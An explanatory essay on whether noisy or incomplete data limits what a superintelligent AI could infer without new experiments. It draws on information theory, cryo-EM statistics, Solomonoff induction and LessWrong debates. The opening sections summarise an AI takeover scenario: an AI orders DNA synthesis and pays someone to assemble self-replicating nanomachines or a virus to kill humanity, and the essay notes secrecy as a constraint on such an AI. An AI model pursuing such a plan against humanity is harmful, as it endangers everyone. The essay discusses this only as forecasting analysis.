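# Noise in data and the need for new experiments as a limit on what reasoning alone can discover

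## The argument and the ideas it uses

Forecasts about advanced AI often depend on how much a machine could discover just by thinking. One position is that noise in the data people have already gathered limits what any amount of processing can learn from them. Noise here means variation in a measurement that does not depend on the quantity being measured. To learn more, even a superintelligence, an AI better than all of humanity at every intellectual task, would have to run new experiments. Two technologies come up often in this debate: a biological weapon able to kill the whole human species, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions.

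Forecasters care about the argument because it bears on how fast a very capable AI could change the physical world. If the argument is right, such an AI would need long and probably visible laboratory work before it could produce its most dangerous inventions. Otherwise, it might produce them within days.

### The 2023 exchange

A short, blunt statement of the argument appears in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum, described how an AI might kill everyone in an interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. The AI would email instructions to a company that makes DNA and proteins to order, then pay someone to mix the delivered materials. The mixture would form a tiny machine that builds with diamond-like material instead of protein. This machine would make "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves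 using air and sunlight. A couple of days later, everyone would die in the same second.

The AI in this story always relies on one-shot designs, which work when first built, with no experiments on them beforehand. One of the hosts later asked whether the scenario needed advances in robotics that nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky said it didn't, and that it needed only an AI smart enough to invent the technology.

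LessWrong members posted the transcript, and in the comments a user whose name the site no longer shows argued at length with abramdemski, who has a doctorate in computer science, about whether a self-improving AI would level off slightly above human ability. The commenter thought it would, partly because of a "hard limit" on advances without new scientific data. Noise in the data limits what any algorithm can extract, the commenter wrote, referring loosely to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for the mathematics. The commenter was completely confident that species-killing bioweapons and diamond nanotechnology would both take large amounts of new data and many new experiments, and that nobody would manage either in a garage.

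### Data, hypotheses and experiments

The appeal to Shannon relies on the idea that information can be measured. The unit is the bit, the amount a person gains by learning which of two equally likely things is true. Learning the result of a fair coin toss therefore gives one bit, while learning which card was drawn from a shuffled 52-card pack gives log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Most real measurements mix signal, the part that depends on what one wants to know, with noise. On a bad phone line, the voice is the signal and the crackle is the noise.

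Learning from data means choosing among hypotheses, which are candidate explanations of what is going on. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is how likely it was before the data came in, and the data raise or lower that probability depending on how well the hypothesis predicted them. A wet street fits both rain and a passing street-cleaning truck. Someone who knows that the town is in a desert starts with a low prior for rain and will think the truck more likely. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where several hypotheses fit the same data equally well, a problem that studying the same data for longer does not solve.

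An experiment can often distinguish between explanations when more observation cannot. Passive observation records what happens anyway, whereas in an experiment somebody changes one thing on purpose and watches what follows. People who take vitamin pills may be healthier because of the pills, or because health-minded people are the ones who buy them, and surveying another million people may not show which. Giving out real and dummy pills by coin toss separates the two explanations. The existing scientific record contains observations as well as the results of every past experiment that somebody wrote up. An AI restricted to that record would still have many experimental results to work with, but it could not choose the next experiment and see the result.

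This restriction also applies to simulations, because they calculate how a system would behave according to a model and don't measure the system itself. This is true even of first-principles simulations, in which the model is the basic laws of physics and nothing is fitted to measurements of the system. A simulation works out what its model already implies, so where the model is wrong, the simulation will be wrong too.

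### The argument in five premises

The commenter did not number anything, and other writers have made parts of the case more fully. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Processing data adds no information about the world.
2. The existing data are too noisy or too incomplete to settle how to build the technology.
3. Known physical laws plus simulation do not fill the gap.
4. So someone must run new experiments, and many of them.
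5. Those experiments take time and facilities, and greater intelligence cannot reduce either by much.

Processing data adds no information, and information theorists have proved a precise version of this claim, called the data processing inequality. Whether the existing data are good enough is an empirical question that depends on the dataset and the task, so the answer may differ between a virus and a nanomachine.

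The commenter claimed that simulation would not let an AI design nanotechnology, even with infinite computing power, because many possible universes with slightly different laws would match everything observed so far and the AI would not know which one it lived in. This is another argument from underdetermination, and it is too strong as stated. Engineers can design bridges even though the same universes fit their data, because all the candidate laws agree about bridges. The commenter would also need to show that the candidate laws disagree about the machine the AI is trying to build.

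The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more practical argument in *Thinkism*, an earlier essay on The Technium that mocks the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He expected people to simulate cells one day, and to run the simulations far faster than life. But somebody would still have to test the simulations against real cells, at the speed of those cells. *Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post answering a near-identical version of Yudkowsky's scenario, rejects as unreasonable two assumptions behind any plan to simulate everything: that a computer can reproduce physical systems at all, and that it can do so at an affordable cost. The second assumption is more doubtful, though a designer may need only an approximation.

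The fourth premise does not fully follow, even if the data are inadequate and simulation cannot make up for it. Those conditions would show that new data are needed, but not that a lot are needed or that passive observation could not supply them. A single well-chosen test might remove most of the uncertainty, and one would expect a superintelligence to be good at choosing tests. The word "many" therefore needs separate evidence.

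Kelly argues that experiments on living things take days at the least and often years, because no amount of intelligence can speed up a cell's metabolism. He did grant that a superhuman AI would accelerate science. *Contra EY* estimates the delay at no less than 30 years, based on the history of inventions that had little earlier work to build on. The Wright brothers took four years to reach a working prototype, and the first mass-produced airplane came 23 years after that. It took 36 years to get from the first synthesis of mRNA vaccines to mass manufacture.

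One reader objected in a comment that such intervals include long stretches when hardly anybody was working on the problem, as with submarines, or when the right materials did not exist. This seems correct, and it makes the list a poor guide to how long the experiments themselves have to take. Another reader agreed that an AI would need lots of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but was unsure that it would have to work as slowly as humans do. The need for secrecy might hold it back more.

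### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The claim "you can't work that out from the data" can mean three things, and the argument changes a good deal depending on the meaning.

The existing data may contain no information about the question, in which case no analysis of them can answer it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a LessWrong essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone with three siblings who mentions that the first is male and the second is female. Even the most brilliant superintelligence conceivable could not tell from this whether the third is male or female. Exactly one bit of information is missing, if the two sexes are equally likely, and thinking harder about the sentence will not supply it, although looking at the family's photographs might.

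Or noise may blur the information. A traveller whose airline limits suitcases to 23 kilograms might weigh one on a bathroom scale whose readings vary randomly by about a kilogram. A reading of 22.8 kilograms slightly favours the suitcase being under the limit, but is not enough to be sure. Averaging a hundred readings would typically reduce the random error to about 100 grams, but the extra readings would be new data. If the scale also reads half a kilogram light every time, even a million readings will not reveal it. An error like this, which many measurements share and averaging does not remove, is called a systematic error.

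The answer may also be intractable, meaning that the known facts determine it but finding it would take more computation than anyone could carry out. The same essay uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through every stop on a list, given a map. The data are complete and free of noise. But a round trip with 30 stops has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe.

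The essay treats finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities as beyond any computer, but that is true only of trying every route. Mathematicians have used cleverer methods to find provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. Greater intelligence can therefore help directly with intractable problems, by finding better methods. It can also help with noisy data, up to a point, by extracting signal that people have overlooked. It does nothing to reduce the need for new experiments.

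People also use experiments to get around intractable calculations. A chemist may measure how a molecule behaves because measuring is easier than computing, even though the laws of physics already determine the result. So a field's reliance on experiments today is weak evidence that its answers can't be derived from what people already know.

When the three limits are separated, much of the commenter's case concerns missing information rather than noise. This is true of the claim about many possible universes and of most of what the commenter, who has a biology degree, went on to say about biology in the Bankless thread. They said that nobody ever collected the data for most of the questions that matter. They made an exception for gene sequences, which they considered good data because machines gather them. They said the rest of the published record has errors hidden in it, and that an AI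 would have to throw nearly all of it away and start again with very large robotic laboratories, keeping the results of failed experiments as well as successful ones. The commenter did not say whether the hidden errors were noise or systematic error.

### The replies

One of the respondent's two answers was to accept that the limit exists but place it "extremely, extremely high". The respondent thought that an AI with unlimited computing power could extrapolate so far from existing data that the limit would not keep it near the human range. With a realistic amount of computing power, the respondent thought the dispute depends again on how quickly the returns to extra effort fall off.

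Neither side offered a calculation. They were arguing about whether AI will level off just above human ability, and a very high ceiling is a good answer to that question. It is a weaker answer when the question is about a particular invention. A library can hold an astronomical number of bits and still lack the one about the third sibling. Similarly, designing a weapon or a nanomachine depends on whether the record contains the facts that the design needs.

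The other answer was that the argument proves too much. Someone in the 1920s could have used the same reasoning to conclude that atomic weapons were impossible, because explosives show diminishing returns and a government that did hundreds of times more research would get bombs only a few times as powerful. This example works well against a forecaster who extends a flattening curve, but it is much weaker against the five premises. Physicists in the 1920s had not yet found the neutron, and nuclear fission was discovered unexpectedly in a chemistry laboratory in 1938. A sceptic who said in 1925 that nobody could design an atomic bomb without new experiments would have been right, but would have done worse on timing, since the bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. *Contra EY* counts 40 years to the bomb, starting from Einstein's paper on relativity.

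The respondent was unsure whether the commenter was right about nanotechnology, and did not insist on it. The respondent argued that an AI only slightly superhuman at politics and engineering would be deadly enough, and that an ordinary virus could replace the diamondoid bacteria in Yudkowsky's story.

The respondent's bomb example doesn't address the five premises because it was meant to answer a different argument. The commenter had also argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, with gains on any task growing only with the logarithm of the effort. As evidence, the commenter cited a paper on how language models' errors shrink as developers add data and computing power. To illustrate the point, the commenter imagined an AI that makes a piece of code 10% faster than the best human programmers can, and 11% faster when given infinite computing power. This argument is about how much extra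 thinking improves results, so it would apply even if the data were perfect. Either this argument or the one about noise could be true without the other.

The respondent's counterexample was the board game Go, where programs quickly went from human level to far beyond it even though their returns were diminishing too. This is decent evidence about returns to intelligence but no evidence about noise, because the rules of Go describe the game completely, and a program can play itself millions of times with no faulty measurements or unknown facts.

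## What noise does to data, and what processing cannot restore

The first premise, that processing data adds no information about the world, rests on the data processing inequality, which takes a few lines to prove. How much the theorem supports the argument depends on how much information noisy data contain before processing. That amount varies greatly with the kind of noise.

### The data processing inequality

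The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits someone learns about X from knowing Y. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a bad phone line, and the listener mishears one report in ten. The toss contains one bit of information, and the mutual information between the toss and what the listener hears is about 0.53 bits. If the listener misheard half the reports, the mutual information would be zero, because what they heard would be no better than a guess.

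Now let X be some fact about the world, Y the data, and Z anything that somebody computes from the data, such as a summary, a cleaned-up picture or a theory. The inequality is:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

*Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, proves this with the chain rule for information. By this rule, the information that Y and Z jointly give about X is what one of them gives, plus whatever the other adds. The data Y gives I(X;Y) bits, and Z adds nothing because it can be computed from Y, so the pair gives exactly I(X;Y). Taken in the other order, Z gives I(X;Z) bits, and Y may add more but can't take any away. The total is the same in either order, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

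The two sides are equal when Z keeps everything in the data that bears on X. Statisticians call such a Z a sufficient statistic. For example, if the errors on a scale are independent and follow a bell curve with the same known spread, an analyst can replace a thousand readings of a weight with their average and lose no information about the weight. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) applies the same condition to forecasting, where a summary of past observations is as useful as the full record only if it is sufficient for the value the forecaster wants to predict.

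A noisy step, however, always loses some information. If the listener passes the coin result to a third person over an equally bad line, the 0.53 bits fall to about 0.32. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes include a stronger version of the inequality for such cases. A line that garbles one message in ten lets through at most 64% of the information that reaches it, whatever the earlier steps are.

Engineers care whether a device will work, and bits are an awkward measure of that. The statistician David Blackwell developed a version of the theorem about decisions, which *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) extends. If one experiment is equivalent to another with noise added, nobody can make better decisions on average with the noisier one, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

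### What the theorem takes for granted

The inequality holds only if Z depends on the world through Y alone. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate cannot recover a digit that the blur erased. A list of the cars registered in the town might identify the digit, but the list is data that the photograph doesn't contain. For an AI working from what people already know, Y must therefore be the entire scientific record.

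Datasets can be more informative together than separately. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give an example in which two coins are tossed independently and a record is made of whether they came out the same. Someone with only the record or only the second toss learns nothing about the first toss, but someone with both knows it exactly. Similarly, two papers might together answer a question that neither helps with alone. A superintelligence that had read everything would probably be good at finding such pairs.

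The theorem also counts against the commenter's idea that an AI should throw away nearly all published biology and start again. Throwing data away is a kind of processing, so an ideal reasoner who knew how reliable each result was could not gain information by doing it and might lose some. The advice makes more sense for a reasoner who can't tell good results from bad ones.

That difference points to another assumption, that the probabilities are given. The ideal reasoner knows how likely each state of the world was before any data came in, and how likely each reading is in each state. Real analysts have to learn much of this from the data, and processing can help them a lot.

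Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied whether processing data can help a program that sorts items into two classes. They proved that no processing can reduce the error rate of a perfectly informed sorter, which knows the average measurements of each class. A practical sorter has to estimate those averages from labelled examples. In their model, for any finite number of examples, some processing step makes it more accurate. The step they used compresses each item's measurements into a shorter list that preserves the direction in which the two classes differ.

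Their approximate formula gives error rates for a case where each item has 1,000 measurements, each class has 100 labelled examples, and the class averages lie two standard deviations of the noise apart. The practical sorter misclassifies about 34% of new items, or about 21% if processing first compresses the 1,000 measurements to 100. The perfectly informed sorter is wrong on 16% either way, so processing brings the practical sorter much closer to the minimum error rate without lowering that minimum. The improvement also depends on additional data, because the analyst finds the right compression by studying a large number of unlabelled examples.

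The proof also sets no limit on computing power, an idealisation that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) drops.

### How much one noisy reading can hold

The inequality would be a severe restriction if noisy data held hardly any information. For one common type of noise there is an exact ceiling. Suppose a reading is the true value plus an independent error that follows the bell curve, which mathematicians call Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the errors, where variance is the square of the typical spread. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channels with input constraints. Gaussian channels* shows, one reading then gives at most

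½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits.

At a ratio of 1, where the errors are as large as the differences to be measured, each reading gives at most half a bit. At a ratio of 0.01, where the errors are ten times as large as the differences, the limit is about 0.007 bits. These limits add up over separate readings, so a thousand readings at this ratio give at most about 7 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of roughly 130. Picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 2,800 such readings.

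The thousand readings provide 7 bits in total only if each measures something different. If they all measure the same quantity, the total is at most 1.7 bits because they repeat one another. A million readings of that quantity would give 6.6 bits. Once there are many readings, each further bit requires about four times as many.

These numbers are small, but many important questions need only a little information. Suppose an effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each reading has the same ratio of 0.01. Someone who averages a thousand readings and judges by the sign of the average will be wrong less than once in a thousand tries.

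The formula also underestimates how much information survives other kinds of noise. For a given variance, Gaussian noise is the most damaging, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes explain, and errors with more structure let more information through. If a bathroom scale's error were always exactly minus one, zero or plus one kilogram, the digits after the decimal point would still be correct, and a reading of 22.8 kilograms would mean a true weight of 21.8, 22.8 or 23.8. An analyst who notices a pattern like this can extract far more from old readings than one who assumes a bell curve. Greater intelligence would help with existing data in this way, among others, and the inequality allows it because the information was already in the readings.

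### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging helped with the suitcase because independent errors partly cancel. The typical error of the average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of readings, even if nobody understands where the noise comes from. Random noise alone is therefore a weak barrier to discovery, since anyone who can keep measuring can reach any precision they like.

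Systematic error behaves differently from random error. Suppose the scale also has a fixed error of about 0.3 kilograms in an unknown direction. The total error is then the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares. The table compares a scale with only random error to a scale with both. It shows how much information each scale provides about the suitcase's weight, in bits, for a traveller who could already guess the weight to within about a kilogram.

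| Readings | Error, random only (kg) | Error, random and shared (kg) | Bits, random only | Bits, random and shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.044 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.300 | 6.64 | 1.80 |

With the shared error, the last 9,900 readings add almost no information. Even infinitely many readings would give at most 1.80 bits, and by the data processing inequality, no analysis of them could extract more.

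The traveller could find most of the shared error by putting an object of known weight on the same scale and taking 100 readings. This would reduce the total error for the suitcase to about 0.14 kilograms. The sceptic is right that this requires new data, but it comes from one easy, well-chosen test. Systematic error is therefore a better reason than random noise to expect that someone will have to run a new experiment.

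### When noise multiplies the data needed

Averaging works when every reading shows the same thing in the same position, but scientists often don't have such readings. Electron microscopists have relied on averaging for decades. *From high symmetry to high resolution in biological electron microscopy*, a commentary on a 1971 paper about reconstructing viruses, describes how they combined similar views of a particle to recover its shape from noisy images. In cryo-electron microscopy, they photograph many frozen copies of a molecule. The electron beam damages the molecules, so they must keep the exposure low, which makes each image extremely noisy. The copies also face in unknown directions.

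Mathematicians study a simplified version of this problem called multi-reference alignment. In one example, a short jingle plays in a loop, and many recordings of it each start at a random point and contain loud hiss. The task is to recover the jingle but not where it begins, because the random starting points make that impossible to determine.

If someone had noted the starting points, an analyst could simply line up the recordings and average them. *Multireference Alignment is Easier with an Aperiodic Translation Distribution* (Abbe, Bendory and colleagues, 2017) explains that the number of recordings needed would then grow as the square of the noise level, so twice the noise would take four times as many recordings. When the hiss is faint, an analyst can work out the starting points by comparing recordings, and the same rule holds.

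When the hiss is loud, this method fails, however many recordings are added. Each new recording has its own unknown starting point, and only that recording contains direct evidence of it. Even an analyst who already knew the jingle could not locate these starting points accurately.

The analyst can still recover the jingle without estimating the starting points, by calculating quantities that don't depend on them. The average loudness is one, but it reveals little about the tune. Products of pairs of points a fixed distance apart give the strength of each frequency, but not how the frequencies line up with one another. Products of three points provide this missing information. However, multiplying three noisy numbers also multiplies their noise. If the noise level is σ, the error in a triple product is around σ³ and its variance around σ⁶, so the analyst needs a number of recordings proportional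 to σ⁶ to average out the error.

Perry, Weed and colleagues (2017), in *The sample complexity of multi-reference alignment*, proved that no other method can beat this rate. Their proof compares two slightly different signals that have the same average and the same pair products. The evidence each recording gives for one signal over the other falls as the sixth power of the noise level σ, so any method needs on the order of σ⁶ recordings to tell them apart. Doubling the noise therefore requires 64 times as much data, instead of 4 times.

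The result holds when the signal has a fixed length and contains every frequency, the noise is Gaussian, the starting points are equally likely, and the noise on each point is at least as large as the overall size of the signal. If some frequencies are missing, the data needed can grow faster, and Perry and colleagues give an example where they grow as the eighth power of the noise level. *Distribution-Free Symmetry Detection in Multi-Reference Alignment at Low SNR* (2026) finds the same pattern in the related task of classifying signals by their symmetry. If the candidates first differ in products of R points, the data needed grow as the noise level to the power 2R.

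Less data is needed under some other conditions. Abbe and colleagues showed that the amount grows only as the fourth power if some starting points are more common than others in a pattern that doesn't repeat around the loop. Knowing in advance that the signal belongs to a suitably restricted family has the same effect, according to *A transversality theorem for semi-algebraic sets with application to signal recovery* (2024). For very long signals, *Multi-Reference Alignment in High Dimensions* (Romanov, Bendory and Ordentlich, 2020) identified a sharp threshold in the noise level, which rises with the length of the signal. Below it, the unknown starting points add almost nothing to the data needed, and above it the amount needed climbs much faster.

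The sixth power seems to matter for real microscopes. Perry and colleagues point out that Fred Sigworth saw the same scaling in 1998 in simulations of two-dimensional images, and that later work confirmed a slightly weaker version of their result for cryo-EM. *Projected multi-reference alignment* (2026) obtained the sixth power again in a model where the instrument records only a projection of each shifted signal, much as a microscope records a flat image of a molecule.

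This is the strongest example of noise acting as a real barrier. If a dataset has a tenth of the recordings that the bound requires, a superintelligence can't make up the difference by thinking harder about them. Knowing more about what the signal can look like might be enough, because it can make the required data grow with the fourth power of the noise instead of the sixth. A tenfold increase in noise would then require ten thousand times as much data instead of a million times as much. An experimenter with access to the instrument has easier options, such as halving the noise or finding a way to record the starting points.

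### Einstein from noise

Processing cannot add information about the world, but it can add structure that looks like information. In the best-known demonstration, an analyst has a portrait of Albert Einstein and a large set of images that contain only random noise. The analyst wrongly believes that the images are noisy, shifted copies of the portrait. When the analyst shifts each image to match the portrait as closely as possible and then averages them, Einstein's face appears in the result.

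The images contained only noise, so averaging them as they were would have produced a uniform grey. But every patch of noise resembles the portrait slightly better in some positions than in others, and the analyst chose the best position each time. The chance resemblances therefore added up in the average, while everything else cancelled. An image is a sum of waves, and the phases of those waves, meaning their positions, largely determine where edges and outlines fall. In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) proved that the phases in the average converge to those of the portrait, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of images. The strengths of the waves need not converge, so the average resembles the portrait but does not reproduce it exactly.

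In 2013 a team published a structure of an HIV molecule in the journal PNAS, and other biologists asked whether the images behind it held any biological signal or only noise. The dispute continued in four more papers in the journal.

Choosing the images can cause the same problem as aligning them. Before they reconstruct a molecule, microscopists search large, noisy pictures for spots that might contain it, often by comparing each spot with a template. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026), in *Structure from Noise*, ran this search on 1,000 pictures of pure noise and collected 200,000 supposed particles. Standard cryo-EM software then sorted and averaged them into images that closely resembled the template, a ribosome in one run and an enzyme in another. In a three-dimensional version, the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.9 with the template. A widely used neural network for finding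 particles also produced repeatable structure from noise.

More data reduces random error but does not remove this error, as Yin and Ling (2026) showed in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*. They studied what happens when an analyst rotates clouds of points to match a template and then averages them. When the clouds are pure noise, the average settles on a version of the template that may be stretched or squashed along its main axes. Extra observations reduce the random scatter around that false result but do not correct it. In their simulation, the template was a Mickey Mouse head made of 4,000 points, and the head became visible after about 10,000 observations of noise.

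A weak real signal does not help much either. In most of the cases that Yin and Ling analysed, the signal's effect on the average is proportional to the square of its strength, so a signal half as strong changes the false result by only a quarter as much. Their model is simpler than cryo-EM because it assumes, for example, that the analyst knows which point in one cloud corresponds to which in another.

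The standard algorithm in this field improves a starting template over many rounds, weighting every possible shift instead of choosing the best one. This reduces the starting template's influence on the result but doesn't remove it. *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) found that with pure noise and unlimited images, the result slowly fades towards zero but keeps the starting template's phases. With a weak signal, the number of rounds needed to lose dependence on the starting template grows at least as fast as one over the signal-to-noise ratio.

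This systematic error comes from the analysis, not the data. The images of noise have zero mutual information with any molecule, so by the inequality the finished picture also has zero, however convincing it looks. Everything recognisable in it came from the template. An analyst can catch the mistake without a new experiment by running the same procedure on artificial noise and checking the result. An AI could do this routinely if it had the raw images. If a laboratory has kept only the finished picture, nobody can undo the alignment, and the AI would have to treat the picture as weak evidence or repeat the measurement.

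### How much of the premise is proved

The premise is a theorem for an ideal reasoner who works from the whole record with the right probabilities. Further thought cannot add to the information that the record contains about a virus or a nanomachine, or improve the best decision that the record can support. Real scientists fall short of that limit, and the theorem does not establish by how much.

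The theorem also does not specify how much can be learned from a given set of data. Mathematicians can calculate how much data the looping jingle requires because they have specified the noise and the unknown shifts exactly. An argument that a virus or a nanomachine can't be designed in one shot would need a similar estimate of the data required to learn the facts the design depends on.

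## How much an ideal reasoner could infer from a few observations

The data processing inequality limits what anyone can learn from a dataset, but that limit would hardly restrict a superintelligence if it were far above anything scientists achieve. Yudkowsky argued that it is that high in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary in the middle. People were still disputing its claim about a falling apple fifteen years later.

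### A picture every ten years

In the story's world, the average person would score 140 on today's IQ scale, and people as able as Einstein are common. One night, stars start becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and observers on Earth see one change per second. People record the changes as ones and zeros. After about a month and a half the changes stop, and they have 4,194,304 bits.

The message nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture made of rows. It has 256 rows of 512 cells, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, physicists have two theories. The first is that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second is that it represents a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. To check that they are not just fitting theories to data they have already seen, they show bright students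 only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the ones after that look much as expected.

The humans in the story represent an AI, and the aliens who sent the pictures represent its makers. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his data extremely inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, although it might still judge Newton's theory more likely.

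The humans read some of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. They later get onto the aliens' internet and have molecules made that assemble into nanomachines, much as the AI does in the Bankless scenario. Since they don't design the nanomachines from the pictures alone, the plot fits the claim that a superintelligence could manage with the existing scientific record better than the claim that it could manage with almost no data.

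### The limit Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky agreed that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it. He said that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed version of it. A bit that has exactly zero correlation with some quantity, across all the worlds the reasoner thinks possible, gives no information about that quantity. He complained that when people hear that a limit exists, they assume it is close to what they are used to.

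A reasoner who eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each bit of data needs 30 bits to find the right one among a billion, while one who eliminates only a quarter with each bit needs about 72.

Yudkowsky also stressed that even the tiniest correlation provides some information, and hardly anything has a correlation of exactly zero with anything else. This is true, but tiny correlations provide so little information that a reasoner may have some evidence about almost everything and still not have enough to build anything. Suppose each clue points to the right answer of a yes-or-no question 50.5% of the time. Each clue then carries about 0.00007 bits, so settling the question would take at least 14,000 independent clues.

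### Solomonoff induction

The ideal that Yudkowsky measured human scientists against is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and it works like this:

1. List all the programs that some general-purpose computer can run.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
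3. Run them all, and discard every program whose output does not begin with the data observed so far.
4. To predict the next bit, add up the weights of the remaining programs that output a one, do the same for those that output a zero, and compare the totals.

The total weight of the programs that fit some data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes M(x) as the probability that a computer's output starts with x when coin tosses supply its program. Coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so M(x) gives more weight to simple explanations.

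For example, suppose the data are the digits 01 repeated ten times. A 30-bit program prints 01 forever. A 45-bit program stores the twenty digits, prints them and then prints only zeros. Both fit the data perfectly, but the first has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight, so the reasoner strongly expects the pattern to continue.

If the shortest program that produces the data is K bits long, a reasoner using this method makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the data go on. The data never rule out that program, so M(x) never falls below 2^−K. M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the reasoner gave to each bit as it arrived. Each time the reasoner guesses wrong, it had given the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so m wrong guesses make the product at most 2^−m. Therefore m cannot exceed K.

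Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sources that involve chance. Hutter explains in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the complexity of the true source bounds the total squared error of the predictions. The result assumes only that the source follows some computable probability distribution. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) consider this a very weak assumption in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

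No computer can carry out the procedure, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce the right output. It still serves as a standard for what the data contain. But the guarantee is weak when there are only a few observations, because all K wrong guesses could come at the start. The bound also depends on which general-purpose computer the reasoner uses to measure program length. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the computer changes the bound only by a constant, and that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of computer. The constant makes no difference over an endless sequence, but it could easily be larger than all the information in three frames of video.

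### From laws to pixels

Some readers defended the apple claim by comparing the size of the laws of physics with the size of an image. One guessed that general relativity or a quantum field theory, the kind of theory physicists use for particles, would take less than a kilobyte of code, or about 8,000 bits. An uncompressed high-definition frame has about 50 million bits, which seems to be far more data than anyone would need to identify the laws.

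But K is the length of a program that outputs the pixels, so the program must specify a planet, a camera, a light source, an apple and the position of every visible blade of grass, as well as the laws of physics. Another reader pointed out that this extra description would be far longer than the laws. The ideal reasoner might therefore prefer a hypothesis with more complicated laws if it had a simpler way of getting from them to the picture. The first reader replied that a megabyte might be enough to link the basic laws to the image. Neither calculated the length, but most of the information in a photograph of a lawn is clearly about that lawn rather than the laws of physics.

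People can be very good at inferring a rule when few steps separate it from the data. In 2022 a LessWrong member posted *Contest: An Alien Message*, a puzzle inspired by Yudkowsky's story. Contestants had two weeks to find a program that would generate an unexplained binary file, and they found one in two days. They worked out that the file was a list of numbers, noticed that some were half of an earlier number, and then found others that were the difference of two neighbouring numbers or their product plus one.

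The contest is good evidence that human-level minds can find an unfamiliar rule with no experiments. But it was a much easier problem than the apple video, because the file recorded every step of the process without measurement noise and used a standard number format. The video records only a small part of a large system, through an instrument the reasoner knows nothing about.

### What the falling apple reveals

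In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal challenged the apple claim. He took it to mean that a superintelligence with no other knowledge would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

He conceded that such a mind would learn a great deal from the first few frames. It might infer from two views of a slightly turned apple that the world contains solid, three-dimensional objects, and a third frame makes it possible to measure acceleration. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 11 millimetres further in each interval than in the one before, a difference an ordinary webcam can detect from a metre away.

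But Newton's theory also holds that all masses attract one another, and a video of two apples falling side by side seems to contradict this, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If each apple weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons and each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². (titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both figures, which makes the acceleration about ten times too low but does not affect his argument.) In ten seconds each apple would move just over a nanometre towards the other, roughly a millionth of the distance that one pixel covers. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the force between the apples.

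Averaging a huge number of videos might not solve this. Air flowing around two apples might push them slightly together every time, and this systematic error would look just like gravity.

The simplest theory that fits the video is that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate. Newton's explanation requires an invisible object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres out of shot. It also requires the force to fall with the square of the distance, and testing that means measuring the force at different distances. Over a metre of height, the Earth's pull changes by about one part in three million. If each video gave the acceleration to within 1%, reducing the random error to the size of that change would take around a billion videos, and lens distortion or air resistance could still hide the change.

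More frames of the same fall don't help much either, as titotal argued. Once the reasoner has guessed that the acceleration is constant, further frames mostly confirm it. If the errors in the apple's measured position are independent, a 21st frame improves the estimate of the acceleration by less than a fifth of a bit, though it might add 50 million bits to the file. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the humans learn little from the fourth picture onward.

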